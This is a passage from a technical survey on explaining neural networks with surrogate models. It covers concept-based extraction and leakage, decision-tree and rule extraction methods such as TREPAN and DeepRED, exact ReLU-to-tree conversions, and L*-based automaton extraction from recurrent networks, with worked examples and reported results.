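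### Predicting concepts: a worked case

To get inputs with names, a builder can train g2 to predict concepts, either from the original input or from the network's hidden activations. Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, use hidden activations. They call a network "concept-decomposable" if a function from inputs to concepts, followed by a function from concepts to outputs, approximates it well. These functions are g2 and g1. Their method, Concept-based Model Extraction (CME), builds both from a trained network:

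1. People label the concepts in a small set of training inputs.
2. For every layer and every concept, CME trains a classifier to predict the concept from that layer's activations.
3. For each concept, CME keeps the classifier with the lowest error. These classifiers, together with the layers that feed them, make up g2.
4. CME applies g2 to all the training inputs and fits a decision tree or logistic regression that predicts the network's answers from the concepts. This is g1.

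Kazhdan and colleagues first tested CME on dSprites, a set of 64 × 64 images that each show a square, an ellipse or a heart. The images cover every combination of six properties: colour, shape, scale, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. One network was trained to classify shape, and another to classify the combination of shape and scale. Both classified every test image correctly. With concept labels for only 100 images, CME produced surrogates with a fidelity of 100.0% for the shape network and 99.3% for the other. Net2Vec, an earlier method for reading concepts from a layer, gave 24.5% and 38.3%. Net2Vec is a weak baseline, since guessing among three equally common shapes would give about 33% for the shape network.

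CME accurately predicted the properties each network needed but predicted the others poorly. A separate classifier trained on the pixels could have learned rotation even if the network kept no information about it. Reading concepts from hidden activations therefore gives some evidence about which concepts the network has available.

The results were worse on CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. Kazhdan and colleagues used 112 yes-or-no concepts, such as beak shape and wing colour. The network named the right species in 82.7% of test images. With concept labels for 15 images per species, CME's surrogate agreed with the network on 74.4% of test images and named the right species in 70.8%.

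Kazhdan and colleagues conclude that the bird network relies on information outside the 112 concepts. Errors in g2 could also explain much of the gap. A quarter of the test images had at least four concepts wrong, and errors accumulate when an answer depends on several concepts. If a g2 predicts shape and scale with 90% accuracy each, but makes its mistakes on different images, it gets one of the two wrong on 20% of images.

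Correcting the 32 most important concepts by hand raised the surrogate's accuracy above 96%. This helps classify birds, but it doesn't help explain the network. The network's accuracy is 82.7%, so the two must give different answers on at least 13% of images.

Kazhdan and colleagues also report the fidelity of a concept bottleneck model, a network trained to predict concepts first and then the label from those concepts alone. This model wasn't trained to imitate the bird network, yet it agreed with that network on 77.5% of images, compared with 74.4% for CME's surrogate. Two classifiers that are usually right will usually agree, so the surrogate's fidelity is weak evidence that it captures how the network decides.

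### Whether the concepts are enough

It would be useful to know whether a set of concepts is sufficient before fitting a surrogate to them, but the formula for the upper limit is hard to apply directly when there are many concepts. The 112 bird concepts have about 5 × 10³³ possible combinations, so almost every photograph could have its own. Most groups of images with the same combination would then contain only one image, and the calculated limit would be close to 1 however bad the concepts were.

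Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, train a model to estimate sufficiency instead. They treat a concept as a direction in the space of one layer's activations, and score an input by how strongly its activations point that way, ignoring weak matches. A small network then tries to rebuild the layer's activations from the concept scores alone, and the remaining layers of the original network turn the rebuilt activations into an answer. The completeness score is

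η = (A_concepts − A_random) / (A_network − A_random),

where A_concepts is the best accuracy this procedure can reach, A_network is the accuracy of the original network and A_random is the accuracy of guessing. A score of 0 means the concepts are no better than guessing, and 1 means they support the same accuracy as the network.

Completeness is a property of the whole set of concepts and can fall sharply when one is missing. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a network that outputs yes when an odd number of m independent concepts are present, each with probability one half. Together, the m concepts have a completeness of 1, but any m − 1 of them have a completeness of 0.

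They also searched for complete sets of concepts automatically. For a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, four concepts reached a completeness of 0.97, which means an accuracy of about 88.8% if guessing gets 50%. One concept responded to phrases with words such as "worst" and "awful", and another to "excellent" and "wonderful". Adding five phrases typical of the "worst" concept to each review lowered the network's average score from 0.516 to 0.103, so the network responds to such phrases.

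For a surrogate, though, this score has the wrong target. It compares answers with the true labels, and two classifiers that are each 90% accurate can disagree on 20% of reviews if they err on different ones. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, replace the true labels with the network's own answers. They prove that for one yes-or-no concept and two possible answers, coded as +1 and −1, the main term of the score is

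½ + ½ Σ_ℓ |E[f(x) | concept = ℓ]| · P(concept = ℓ).

This is the upper limit derived above, written with averages. In the four-input network, the concept "the first half is full" holds for 4 of the 16 possible inputs, and the network outputs yes for all of them. For the other 12, it outputs yes three times and no nine times, which averages −0.5 if yes counts as 1 and no as −1. The formula gives ½ + ½(1 × 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.75) = 0.8125, or 13 of 16. Calculating this limit requires only counting, without training a model.

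The more recent *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) uses information theory to describe concepts C as complete for a label Y when I(Y; X | C) ≈ 0. This quantity, the conditional mutual information, is how much the input X reveals about Y to someone who already knows C. If Y is the network's answer in the running example, the conditional mutual information is 0 when C is the two counts. When C is the total, it is 0.34 bits, all from the six inputs with two ones, out of the 0.99 bits of uncertainty about the answer before C is known.

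### When the input map does the network's work

The perfect result for the dSprites shape network is less impressive than it looks, because the network's answer and the surrogate's most important input are both the shape. The extracted tree only has to attach a class number to each shape. The difficult part, recognising a heart among 4,096 pixels, happens inside g2, which consists mostly of the original network. This is close to the empty solution g2 = f. The film-review concepts have a similar weakness, since two of the four collect negative phrases and the other two mostly collect positive ones.

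In these cases the problem is easy to spot because the concepts resemble the answers. It is much harder to spot when a concept's name doesn't resemble the answer but its score carries information beyond the concept, which researchers call leakage. Suppose g2 gives the four-input network's surrogate a single score for "the first half is full". The score is 0.9 when the first half is full, 0.2 when only the second half is full, and 0.1 when neither is. Anyone who checks the concept by rounding the score to 0 or 1 will find it correct on all 16 inputs. But the surrogate "yes if the score is above 0.15" also agrees with the network on all 16, while a surrogate that knew only whether the first half is full could agree on at most 13. A reader would wrongly conclude that the network ignores the second half.

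Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, found this pattern in a trained model. The correct answer was yes when either of two concepts was present, and with weak supervision of the concepts, the score for one came to reveal the other as well as the answer. Their measure of this leakage for a concept c with score ĉ is

max(0, [I(ĉ, y) − I(c, y)] / H(y)),

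where H(y) is the uncertainty about the label y, and I(c, y) is how much of it c removes. In the example above, with the network's answer as y, the score removes all the uncertainty and the true concept removes 38%, so the leakage is 0.62. A companion measure covers information that one concept's score carries about the other concepts.

Leakage may not show up at all in ordinary accuracy figures. Parisini and colleagues compared two models of 3D shapes that both had perfect accuracy on the concepts and on the task. When they replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values, one model's task accuracy was unaffected, while the other's ended up 67 percentage points below what a final stage trained on the true values could achieve. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) tests for leakage differently, using artificial data in which the experimenter controls how much the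 label depends on information outside the concepts.

### Limiting what the map can carry

These studies mostly concern networks built around concepts, but the same thing can happen when someone trains g2 and g1 together to match an existing network, because training rewards g2 for passing on anything that improves the match. A very simple g1 makes this worse. When Parisini and colleagues used a linear final stage for tasks in which concepts interact, leakage rose in seven of nine comparisons because the concept scores encoded the interactions that the final stage could not represent.

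Finishing g2 before starting on g1 removes that reward, but not all the leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to give probabilities for two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", and then froze it. They used a set of digits with no fours or fives and equal numbers of odd and even digits. Both concepts were therefore always false, and should have been useless for telling odd from even. Yet a second network, given only the two probabilities, classified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy. A digit that looks a little like a four gets a slightly higher "is a four" probability than one that looks nothing like it, and these small differences carry information about which digit it is.

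Rounding each score to yes or no removes such differences. It would bring the limit in the four-input example back to 13. Parisini and colleagues found leakage close to zero in models that round their concepts and train the two stages separately. Rounding is less effective when there are many concepts, because together they can still encode the input, so the number of concepts needs a limit too. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of random, meaningless yes-or-no concepts captured more about the digits than one might expect.

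The classifiers inside g2 also need limited capacity because a sufficiently flexible g2, like an unrestricted alignment map, can find structure that the network never learned. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a simple classifier predicted the sentiment of 300 film-review sentences better than chance from the activations of a BERT language model with random weights. Repeating the construction of g2 on a randomised copy of the network shows how much of a concept's apparent presence comes from the inputs and the classifier. Even if a concept passes this test, the trained network may encode it without using it.

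Builders can also explain g2 itself. Yeh and colleagues used artificial images whose labels were determined by five of 15 shapes, and showed people the ten image patches closest to each discovered concept. Participants identified all five shapes, compared with an average of three for an earlier method, ACE. However, such a display shows only the strongest matches, and in the digit experiment the leaked information was in the scores of images that did not contain the concept.

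Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is worth keeping, since real concept sets are nearly always incomplete. On the bird photographs with only 22 concepts, a model without leakage was 47.6% accurate. Another model used 500 unnamed values alongside the concepts, and its training penalised wrong answers made when it was given the true concept values. It reached 73.3% and still responded well when people corrected its concepts. For a typical species, about four of this model's five most heavily weighted inputs matched those of the model without leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that both models offer a partial explanation, so one may as well use the more accurate one.

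This argument is reasonable for a classifier but weaker for a surrogate, which is meant to be read. Most of the gain comes from values that nobody can name, and it may not reflect missing concepts. Parisini and colleagues found that a classifier given the true values of 22 bird concepts reached 83.6%, which suggests that poor concept predictions account for much of the 47.6%. They also cite earlier results for a concept embedding model, a leaky design whose accuracy on the birds barely changed when its developers removed up to 90% of the concepts. If a builder adds unnamed values to g2, reporting fidelity with and without them would show how much of the match the named concepts provide.

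### Valid inputs and the direction of the map

"Valid inputs" in Definition 3 can naturally be read as the points in ℝ^a1 that g2 produces from inputs the network could receive. The two counts then have nine valid pairs when the inputs are binary. Elsewhere in their survey, Huang and colleagues scale inputs to lie between 0 and 1, which makes any pair of numbers between 0 and 2 valid.

At an invalid point, g1's answer can't be checked against the network because no network input corresponds to that point. For example, the rules "yes if either count equals 2" and "yes if either count is at least 2" agree on all nine valid pairs but disagree at (3, −1). Neither rule is wrong there, and no fidelity test on real inputs can distinguish them.

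People can easily reach such points by asking what would happen if one value changed. Suppose g2 returns the first count and the total. An exact surrogate exists because the second count is the total minus the first count. Given an input with the values (0, 1), someone might ask what would happen if the first half were full and the total stayed the same. The surrogate would output yes for (2, 1), but the second half would have to contain −1 ones.

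When the surrogate's inputs are concepts, a careful encoding prevents some of these cases. Kazhdan and colleagues treat shape as one concept with several values, so an image can't be labelled both a square and a circle, as it could be if each shape were a separate concept. But a valid combination of concepts can still describe the image wrongly. In the bird experiment, g2 produced every combination from a real photograph, and a quarter of them contained at least four mistakes.

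LIME avoids the problem of unreachable points because its map h_x runs the other way, from on-off switches to altered copies of x. For x = (1, 1, 0, 1), with switches for x1, x2 and x4, each of the eight settings gives an input the network can process. For example, switching off x2 gives (1, 0, 0, 1), for which the network outputs no. LIME fits g1 by comparing g1(z) with f(h_x(z)) for switch settings z, whereas a model explanation compares g1(g2(x)) with f(x).

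However, the altered inputs may be unrealistic. A photograph with missing patches looks unlike anything in the training data. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that also starts from switch settings, is meant to use the network's average output when the switched-on features keep their values. Poyiadzi and colleagues point out that calculating this average takes so much computation that in practice KernelSHAP approximates it, for instance by assuming the features are independent. h_x also cannot replace g2, because it only produces variations of x.

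Some methods also map the simpler inputs back to the original space. LEAP, another local method that Poyiadzi and colleagues compare, projects the area around an instance into fewer dimensions and samples points there. It then maps those points back to the original space and fits its surrogate there. A reverse map lets the builder choose a point in the simpler space and run the network on the corresponding original input. With g2 alone, the builder has to start from original inputs, and the number of them that map to each simpler input varies. In the example network, four inputs have the counts (1, 1) and only one has (2, 2).

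## Fitting trees, rules and linear models by querying the network

Once a builder has settled on an input map g2, fitting the surrogate g1 is mostly ordinary machine learning, except that the answers to be learned come from the network. Most methods follow four steps:

1. Collect inputs, usually the network's training data, and perhaps generate more.
2. Run the network on each input x and record f(x).
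3. Fit g1 to predict f(x) from g2(x).
4. Compare g1(g2(x)) with f(x) on fresh inputs that played no part in the fitting.

The surrogate is fitted to the network's outputs instead of the true labels because it should reproduce the network's mistakes. Suppose the developers of the four-input network wanted it to output yes only when the first two inputs are both 1. A tree fitted to the true labels would output no for (0, 0, 1, 1), so it wouldn't reveal that the network outputs yes. The network can also label any input, including those with no recorded true label.

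A surrogate fitted this way may predict real outcomes poorly. In *Faithful to What?* (2025), a linear surrogate closely matched a network that predicts medical insurance costs, but underperformed on the actual costs.

Hall (2018), in *On the Art and Science of Explainable Machine Learning*, tested the procedure on simulated data in which only four of the 12 features affected the label and random noise flipped about 15% of the labels. Hall trained a large set of decision trees, then fitted a single surrogate tree to their combined predictions. The surrogate tree prominently displayed the four real features. Hall considers ordinary cross-validation good enough for most such work, but warns that little theory guarantees that a surrogate tree resembles the model, so the tree should always be reported with its error.

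### Seven leaves or three

For the four-input network, a person can label all 16 binary inputs and fit an exact tree by hand. On the raw inputs, the tree needs seven leaves. It tests x1 first, then x2 if x1 is 1. If both are 1, the output is yes. Otherwise the output depends on x3 and x4, and the tree needs two copies of those tests, one for x1 = 0 and one for x1 = 1 with x2 = 0.

Three leaves are enough for a tree on the two counts. It outputs yes if the first count is 2, yes if the second count is 2, and no otherwise. Both trees match the same network exactly, but g2 now performs two additions that the first tree had to spell out case by case.

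The difference in tree size grows quickly with the number of pairs. If a network outputs yes when any of k pairs is full, the same construction gives a tree with 2^(k+1) − 1 leaves on the raw inputs and one with k + 1 leaves on the counts. For ten pairs, the trees have 2,047 and 11 leaves.

### TREPAN

Real networks have too many possible inputs to list, so a tree has to be fitted to a sample of them. Each test in the tree divides the examples between two branches, which leaves fewer examples for choosing the tests below it. With 270 patients, a balanced tree with 15 tests would choose each of its eight lowest tests from about 34 patients. A builder can do little about this with the true labels alone, but can use the network to label additional, generated patients.

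TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik presented in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* in the 1990s, was built around this advantage. It first replaces the labels of the training examples with the network's answers. It then grows a tree one node at a time, choosing at each step the node n with the highest value of

reach(n) × (1 − fidelity(n)),

where reach(n) is the estimated fraction of inputs that arrive at n, and fidelity(n) is how often the tree agrees with the network on them. The product is the fraction of all inputs that the tree gets wrong at that node. In the four-input network, suppose the first test is on x1. Half the inputs have x1 = 1, and the best single answer for them, yes, is wrong on three of eight, which gives ½ × 3/8 = 3/16. For x1 = 0, the best answer is wrong on two of eight, which gives 1/8. TREPAN would work on the x1 = 1 branch next.

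Before choosing a test at a node, TREPAN generates more examples if it has fewer than a set minimum, which was 1,000 in Craven and Shavlik's experiments. Each generated example must satisfy the conditions on the path from the top of the tree to that node. At a node for x1 = 1 and x2 = 0, for instance, TREPAN would keep those two values and draw x3 and x4 at random. It draws each feature separately from that feature's distribution in the training data, so it can produce a patient whose height and weight would hardly ever occur together.

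TREPAN can combine several features in one m-of-n test, which holds when at least m of n listed conditions are true. To build a test, it starts with the best single condition and tries adding another, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. It scores each test by the gain ratio, which is the reduction in uncertainty about the network's answer divided by the uncertainty about which branch an example will take. In the running example, testing x1 alone scores 0.11, and "2 of {x1, x2}" scores 0.47. Following this with "2 of {x3, x4}" gives an exact tree with three leaves on the raw inputs. The m-of-n tests now do the counting inside g1 that was previously done in g2.

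A node becomes a leaf when the network almost always gives the same answer there. TREPAN keeps querying until it estimates more than a 95% chance that the most common answer covers at least 95% of the node's inputs. Craven and Shavlik also limited every tree to 15 tests to keep it readable.

They evaluated it on networks with at most one hidden layer of up to 40 units.

| Task | Features | Examples | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity | Average tests per tree |
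|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 13 | 303 | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| Promoters in DNA | 57 | 468 | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
| Protein-coding DNA | 64 | 20,000 | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional voting | 15 | 435 | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

The extracted trees were more accurate on all four tasks than trees that C4.5, a standard algorithm, learned from the true labels, although the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. On protein-coding DNA, C4.5's tree used 155 tests to reach 90.3% accuracy. TREPAN's tree used ten longer tests with 36 conditions in total, which is still much less to read. The promoter tree is the weakest explanation of its network, since it agreed with the true labels slightly more often than with the network.

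### Sampling from a better model of the inputs

Bastani and colleagues also generated examples at each node, but drew them from a mixture of bell-shaped distributions fitted to the training inputs. Features are independent within each component of the mixture, but different components can represent different kinds of patient, so the generated examples preserve some of the relationships between features.

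This mixture also makes it faster to sample inputs for nodes deep in the tree. An older method drew inputs from the whole distribution and threw away those that did not reach the node. If every test splits the inputs evenly, a node ten tests down receives one input in 1,024, so getting 1,000 examples takes about a million draws. In Bastani and colleagues' method, the tests on the path set a lower and an upper limit for each feature. The method reweights the components by how much of each lies within the limits, picks one, and draws each feature from the part of its bell curve between the limits, so every sampled input reaches the node.

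The method then picks the test that most reduces the impurity

H(f, C) = (1 − Σ_y P(f(x) = y | C)²) · P(C),

where C is the set of conditions leading to a node and y ranges over the possible answers. Impurity is 0 when the network gives one answer throughout the node. For the four-input network, it starts at 0.492. Testing x1 lowers it by 0.070, and testing whether the first count is 2 lowers it by 0.211, three times as much.

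Bastani and colleagues prove that, with enough samples, the extracted tree approaches the tree the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited data. This convergence makes the tree more stable but does not guarantee that it is close to the network. When they extracted ten trees from one diabetes model, pairs of trees shared an average of 52% of their tests at 2,000 samples per test and 67% at 20,000. For the method that threw draws away, the figures were 22% and 25%.

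Their comparison with CART, another standard tree algorithm, included neural networks trained on three small medical datasets of 97 to 569 patients. They measured fidelity with the F1 score, which falls with both missed and false positives and is 1 for perfect agreement.

| Task | Fidelity of extracted tree | Fidelity of CART tree |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.956 | 0.949 |
| Dermatology | 0.997 | 0.964 |
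| Prostate cancer | 0.842 | 0.820 |

The new samples helped every time, but not by much.

The 31-node diabetes tree was extracted from a random forest rather than a neural network. Among patients over 50 with high cholesterol, it assigned a low risk to those with certain unrelated diagnoses, such as a fungal nail infection. A physician suggested that these patients had probably seen a doctor in the past year, who might have advised them on reducing their risk. Bastani and colleagues then confirmed that the pattern was present in both the data and the forest. The forest predicted poorly, with an F1 score of 0.24, and the tree gave the forest's developers a specific fault to look for.

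### More recent surrogates

Newer work has mostly kept the label-and-fit procedure. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, point out that solvers built to find the best tree or rule list for a dataset can also fit surrogates if the true labels are replaced with the network's. Such a solver optimizes the whole tree at once, so it avoids the weakness of TREPAN and CART, which choose each test without accounting for later ones.

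*ReasonX* (2026) estimates fidelity separately at each leaf of its surrogate trees, which is an improvement for someone relying on one prediction. For example, the tree that checks only the first count is always right at the leaf where the count is 2, but is right on only nine of 12 inputs at the other leaf.

Fidelity figures from small networks of the 1990s are weak evidence about deeper ones. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) measured the fidelity of local surrogates on five datasets, using increasingly complex networks. Linear surrogates quickly became unfaithful, and the fidelity of ordinary decision trees levelled off or fell after two or three layers. Such trees test one feature at a time, so they can only approximate a curved boundary with a series of steps. A hybrid of a tree and a neural network stayed much more faithful, but it lacks the simple tests that make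 ordinary trees easy to read. These surrogates had to match the network only near one input, which is easier than matching it on all inputs.

### A linear model for each of 8,922 medical codes

Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze (2021), in *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions*, also fitted linear surrogates to a text classifier, DR-CAML, a neural network with over six million parameters. It reads a hospital discharge summary and gives a probability for each of 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes. The dataset had 47,724 summaries.

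Wood-Doughty and colleagues fitted one linear model, which they call a proxy, to DR-CAML's log probability for each code. The input map was a bag of words, which records the words in a summary but not their order. A penalty on the weights pushed many of them to zero. For comparison, they trained logistic regressions on the true codes and checked how well both sets of models matched DR-CAML on unseen summaries.

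| Agreement with DR-CAML | Trained on true codes | Trained on DR-CAML's outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | −0.195 | 0.794 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.036 | 0.498 |
| AUC, averaged over codes | 0.734 | 0.980 |
| AUC, all codes pooled | 0.936 | 0.995 |
| F1, averaged over codes | 0.012 | 0.052 |
| F1, all codes pooled | 0.353 | 0.416 |

The proxies did better on every measure in the comparison, which is good evidence for using the network's labels. It is less clear how faithful the proxies are to the network. Their AUC, the chance that a proxy gives a higher score to a case DR-CAML marks positive than to one it marks negative, is nearly perfect. But they did badly on F1, which requires a definite yes or no for each code.

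Wood-Doughty and colleagues call the proxies "quite faithful" and attribute the low F1 scores to applying a cut-off of 0.5 to outputs that are not proper probabilities. A better cut-off might well help. But most codes are rare, so a proxy can rank a few positives above thousands of easy negatives and still put many false positives near the top. Measured against the true codes, 70.1% of DR-CAML's eight highest-ranked codes per summary were correct, compared with 48.3% for the proxies and 54.7% for the logistic regressions. This measure doesn't use the 0.5 cut-off, although differences in scale between the separately fitted proxies could still affect it.

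The bag of words probably also reduces the proxies' fidelity. It represents "fever but no pain" and "pain but no fever" identically, while DR-CAML can use short runs of words. The proxies therefore seem more useful for seeing which words raise the score for a code than for predicting the codes DR-CAML will assign. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest checking that the two models agree on a case before using the proxy to explain it.

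### Extracting rules layer by layer

All these methods treat the network as a black box. Others also use its hidden units. Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen (2016), in *DeepRED*, extract rules one layer at a time, starting from the output. For the four-input network, their method would work as follows:

1. Fit a tree that predicts the answer from the last hidden layer. Here, the answer is yes if h1 is above 0.5, or otherwise if h2 is above 0.5.
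2. For each condition in that tree, fit another tree that predicts from the layer below whether the condition holds. The condition on h1 holds when x1 and x2 are both 1.
3. Repeat until the conditions refer only to the original inputs.
4. Substitute the lower rules into the higher ones, and delete contradictions and redundant conditions.

The merged rules for yes are the same three paths that lead to yes in the seven-leaf tree. The rules from the first two steps are easier to follow and describe what each hidden unit detects, which a tree fitted only to the network's inputs and outputs cannot do.

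Merging takes a lot of memory and time. Zilke and colleagues ran DeepRED 141 times on five networks with different settings, and 65 of the runs exceeded 10 GB of memory or 24 hours. For a network that recognised the handwritten digit 1, only four of 21 runs finished, and none would have if the researchers had not first removed unimportant pixels.

DeepRED's best result was on a network that outputs whether an odd number of its eight inputs are 1. Given 150 of the 256 possible input combinations, it extracted rules that matched the network perfectly, while C4.5, fitted to the network's labels for the same 150, did no better than chance on the other 106. The network processes its inputs in small groups, so DeepRED needed examples covering only the combinations within each group, whereas C4.5 needed all 256. But anyone who has this network could run it on the other 106 combinations. Examining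 the network's internals becomes a real advantage when there are too many combinations to try, such as the trillion or so for 40 binary inputs.

Even then, the rules might be unreadable. For eight inputs, the perfect set had 128 rules with eight conditions each, or 1,024 conditions in total. If g2 counted the ones, the single rule "yes if the count is odd" would be enough. DeepRED also did worse than C4.5 on an artificial problem that a plain tree could express easily, so using the hidden units does not always help.

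In a follow-up, *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017) retrain the network to make its rules easier to extract. The rules then describe the retrained network, so the method is only an option for someone free to replace the original.

### Exact conversions

*Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every feedforward ReLU network has an exactly equivalent decision tree, so no approximation is needed. *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) and *Synthesizing Programmatic Policies with Actor-Critic Algorithms and ReLU Networks* (2023) give algorithms for building the tree. Each test in the tree checks whether a hidden unit is on, and each leaf holds the linear formula for the resulting pattern of on and off units.

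The four-input network becomes a short, readable tree with two tests, x1 + x2 > 1 and x3 + x4 > 1. Its four leaves contain the four formulas given earlier.

Few networks convert so neatly. The number of leaves can double with each hidden unit, and even when far fewer patterns occur, the formulas may be long. Each of the 78 regions that Chu and colleagues found in their boot-and-bag network needs its own weight for each of the 784 pixels. The 78 formulas take about 61,000 numbers, not counting the boundaries of the regions, while the network itself has about 6,300. Preto and Finger (2025) explain in *Regional, Lattice and Logical Representations of Neural Networks* that a list of regions can be exponentially longer than the network it describes. The network uses the same weights in many regions, but their combined effect has to be written out separately for each region in the list.

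The individual formulas may not be readable either. For a network that distinguished coats from pullovers, Chu and colleagues found that the exact weights formed cluttered images. Training the network with sparse, non-negative weights made the coat's collar and the pullover's shoulders stand out, and test accuracy fell only from 86.8% to 86.7%. Like retraining for DeepRED, this method produces a more readable network but doesn't explain the original.

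Vidal and Ferry describe a compromise that requires exact agreement only on plausible inputs, such as those in regions that contain data. The three-leaf tree on the counts meets this standard if the four-input network receives only zeros and ones.

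## Extracting finite automata from sequence models

Trees, rules and linear models take a fixed number of inputs, but sentences and event logs vary in length. The usual surrogate for a network that processes such sequences is a deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA has a finite number of states, one of which is the start state. It reads a string one symbol at a time, and the current state and symbol determine the next state. Some states are accepting, and the DFA accepts a string if it is in one of them when the string ends.

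An automaton that recognizes strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's needs only two states, "even" and "odd". Reading an a switches between them, and reading a b changes nothing. A decision tree that tests one symbol at a time would need 2^n leaves for strings of length n. An automaton simplifies the four-input network much less. The network always reads exactly four digits, and the smallest automaton that accepts only its yes inputs has nine states, several of which mainly track the position.

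Automata suit recurrent neural networks (RNNs) because both read one symbol at a time. An RNN stores a list of numbers, its hidden state, and computes the next hidden state from the current one and the next symbol. A classifier then turns the final hidden state into "accept" or "reject". An RNN is therefore a kind of automaton, but possibly with infinitely many states.

### Strings instead of vectors

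In Definition 3, f has a fixed number of inputs, s1, so the definition does not strictly cover an RNN, even though Huang and colleagues count automata as model explanations. It can be extended to cover RNNs in two ways.

In one reading, g2 only encodes the string as a sequence of symbols and g1 is the automaton. The condition a1 ≤ s1 then has no meaning, because neither function has a fixed number of inputs. Padding every string to the same length would make the condition meaningful, but the explanation would cover only strings up to that length.

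In the other reading, g2 runs the RNN and returns the group number of its hidden state, and g1 looks up whether that group is accepting. This gives a1 = 1, but g2 contains the whole network, much like the empty solution g2 = f. The groups explain something only if the current group and the next symbol always determine the next group, so that a person can follow the moves between groups without running the network.

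### Learning an automaton from queries

Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, use both readings. Their method builds on L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton from a teacher that answers two kinds of question:

- **Membership query:** does the language include this string?
- **Equivalence query:** is this automaton correct? If not, the teacher returns a counterexample, a string on which the automaton is wrong.

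Running the trained RNN on a string answers a membership query. L* records the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a string and each column for a continuation, and the entry shows whether the network accepts the string followed by the continuation. L* treats strings with identical rows as leading to the same state of the automaton.

Mascherbauer and Aichernig (2026) explain in *A Verified Implementation of the L*-Algorithm in Lean* that the table must be closed and consistent before it defines an automaton. The table is closed if adding one symbol to a listed string always gives a string with the same row as some listed string. It is consistent if any two listed strings with the same row still have matching rows after the same symbol is added to both.

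One example is an RNN with a single hidden value h, which starts at 0. Each a adds 1 to h, up to a maximum of 3, and each b leaves it unchanged. The network accepts when h is 0 or 2. Its developers wanted it to accept strings with an even number of a's, and it classifies strings with up to three a's correctly.

L* starts with the empty string as its only listed string and its only continuation. The network accepts the empty string and b but rejects a. No listed string has a's row, "no", so the table is not closed. L* therefore adds a to the listed strings and queries the network on aa and ab.

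| String | Listed or extension | Accepted with nothing added? |
|---|---|---|
| empty | listed | yes |
| a | listed | no |
| b | extension | yes |
| aa | extension | yes |
| ab | extension | no |

The table is now closed and consistent. It has two different rows, so L* proposes the two-state automaton for an even number of a's.

### Checking the proposal against the hidden states

Nobody can run the network on every string, and random strings may take a long time to reveal a rare difference. Weiss and colleagues instead build a second, rougher automaton by dividing the hidden states into groups. Each group becomes one state of this automaton, and a single hidden state from the group determines where each symbol leads.

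The method explores the two automata in parallel, starting with short strings. If the network and the proposed automaton give different outputs for a string, that string is a counterexample. The two automata also conflict when one group corresponds to two states of the proposed automaton. Some continuation must distinguish those states, so the method appends it to the strings that reached the group and runs the network on the longer strings. If the network's output for any of them differs from the proposed automaton's, L* gets a counterexample. Otherwise, the group mixes hidden states that behave differently, and a classifier splits it in two.

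In the example, all hidden states start in one group, and the continuation that distinguishes "even" from "odd" is the empty one:

1. The empty string gives h = 0 and a gives h = 1. The network accepts the first and rejects the second, as proposed, so the method splits the group at 0.5.
2. The strings a and aa give h = 1 and h = 2, which are still in one group. The network again agrees with the proposal, and the method splits the group at 1.5.
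3. The strings aa and aaa lead to a further split, at 2.5.
4. The strings aaa and aaaa both give h = 3. The proposed automaton rejects aaa and accepts aaaa, but the network rejects both, so aaaa is a counterexample.

The first table assigned the empty string and aa to the same state. The continuation aa separates them, because the network accepts aa but rejects aaaa. L* adds this continuation and its suffix a as new columns.

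| Listed string | Nothing added | a added | aa added |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty | yes | no | yes |
| a | no | yes | no |
| aa | yes | no | no |
| aaa | no | no | no |

Every one-symbol extension repeats one of these rows. The new automaton has four states, for zero, one, two, and three or more a's, and each matches one group of hidden states. The comparison finds no more conflicts, so extraction stops. The automaton shows that the network stops counting at three.

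Mascherbauer and Aichernig used the proof-checking language Lean to prove that L* always finishes if some DFA recognises the teacher's language exactly and every counterexample is genuine. They also proved that, under these conditions, its automaton is never larger than the smallest correct one. For the automaton to be correct, the teacher must also never approve a wrong proposal.

When a network serves as the teacher, its counterexamples are genuine because the method checks each one on the network. But the method can approve a wrong proposal when the two automata agree with each other and both differ from the network. Weiss and colleagues reduce this risk by supplying one accepted and one rejected string at the start, and by making the first split much finer than later ones. The first split cuts along ten dimensions of the hidden state, allowing up to 1,024 groups. One extraction still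 stopped at two states, although the network had learned from a five-state automaton, and the result matched the network poorly.

### Small automata and unexpected mistakes

Weiss and colleagues tested the method on GRUs and LSTMs, two common kinds of RNN. They trained every network until it made no mistakes on its training strings. On the seven Tomita languages, a standard benchmark whose automata have at most five states, the method recovered the correct automaton in under two seconds each time.

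They also trained 54 networks on randomly generated automata with five or ten states, and limited each extraction to 30 seconds. In 36 cases, extraction finished and produced an automaton that accepts exactly the same language as the original. Some of the other extractions reached the time limit with automata of more than 100 states. In 16 of the 18 combinations of network and language size, the extracted automata still agreed with their networks on an average of over 99.7% of strings at every length tested.

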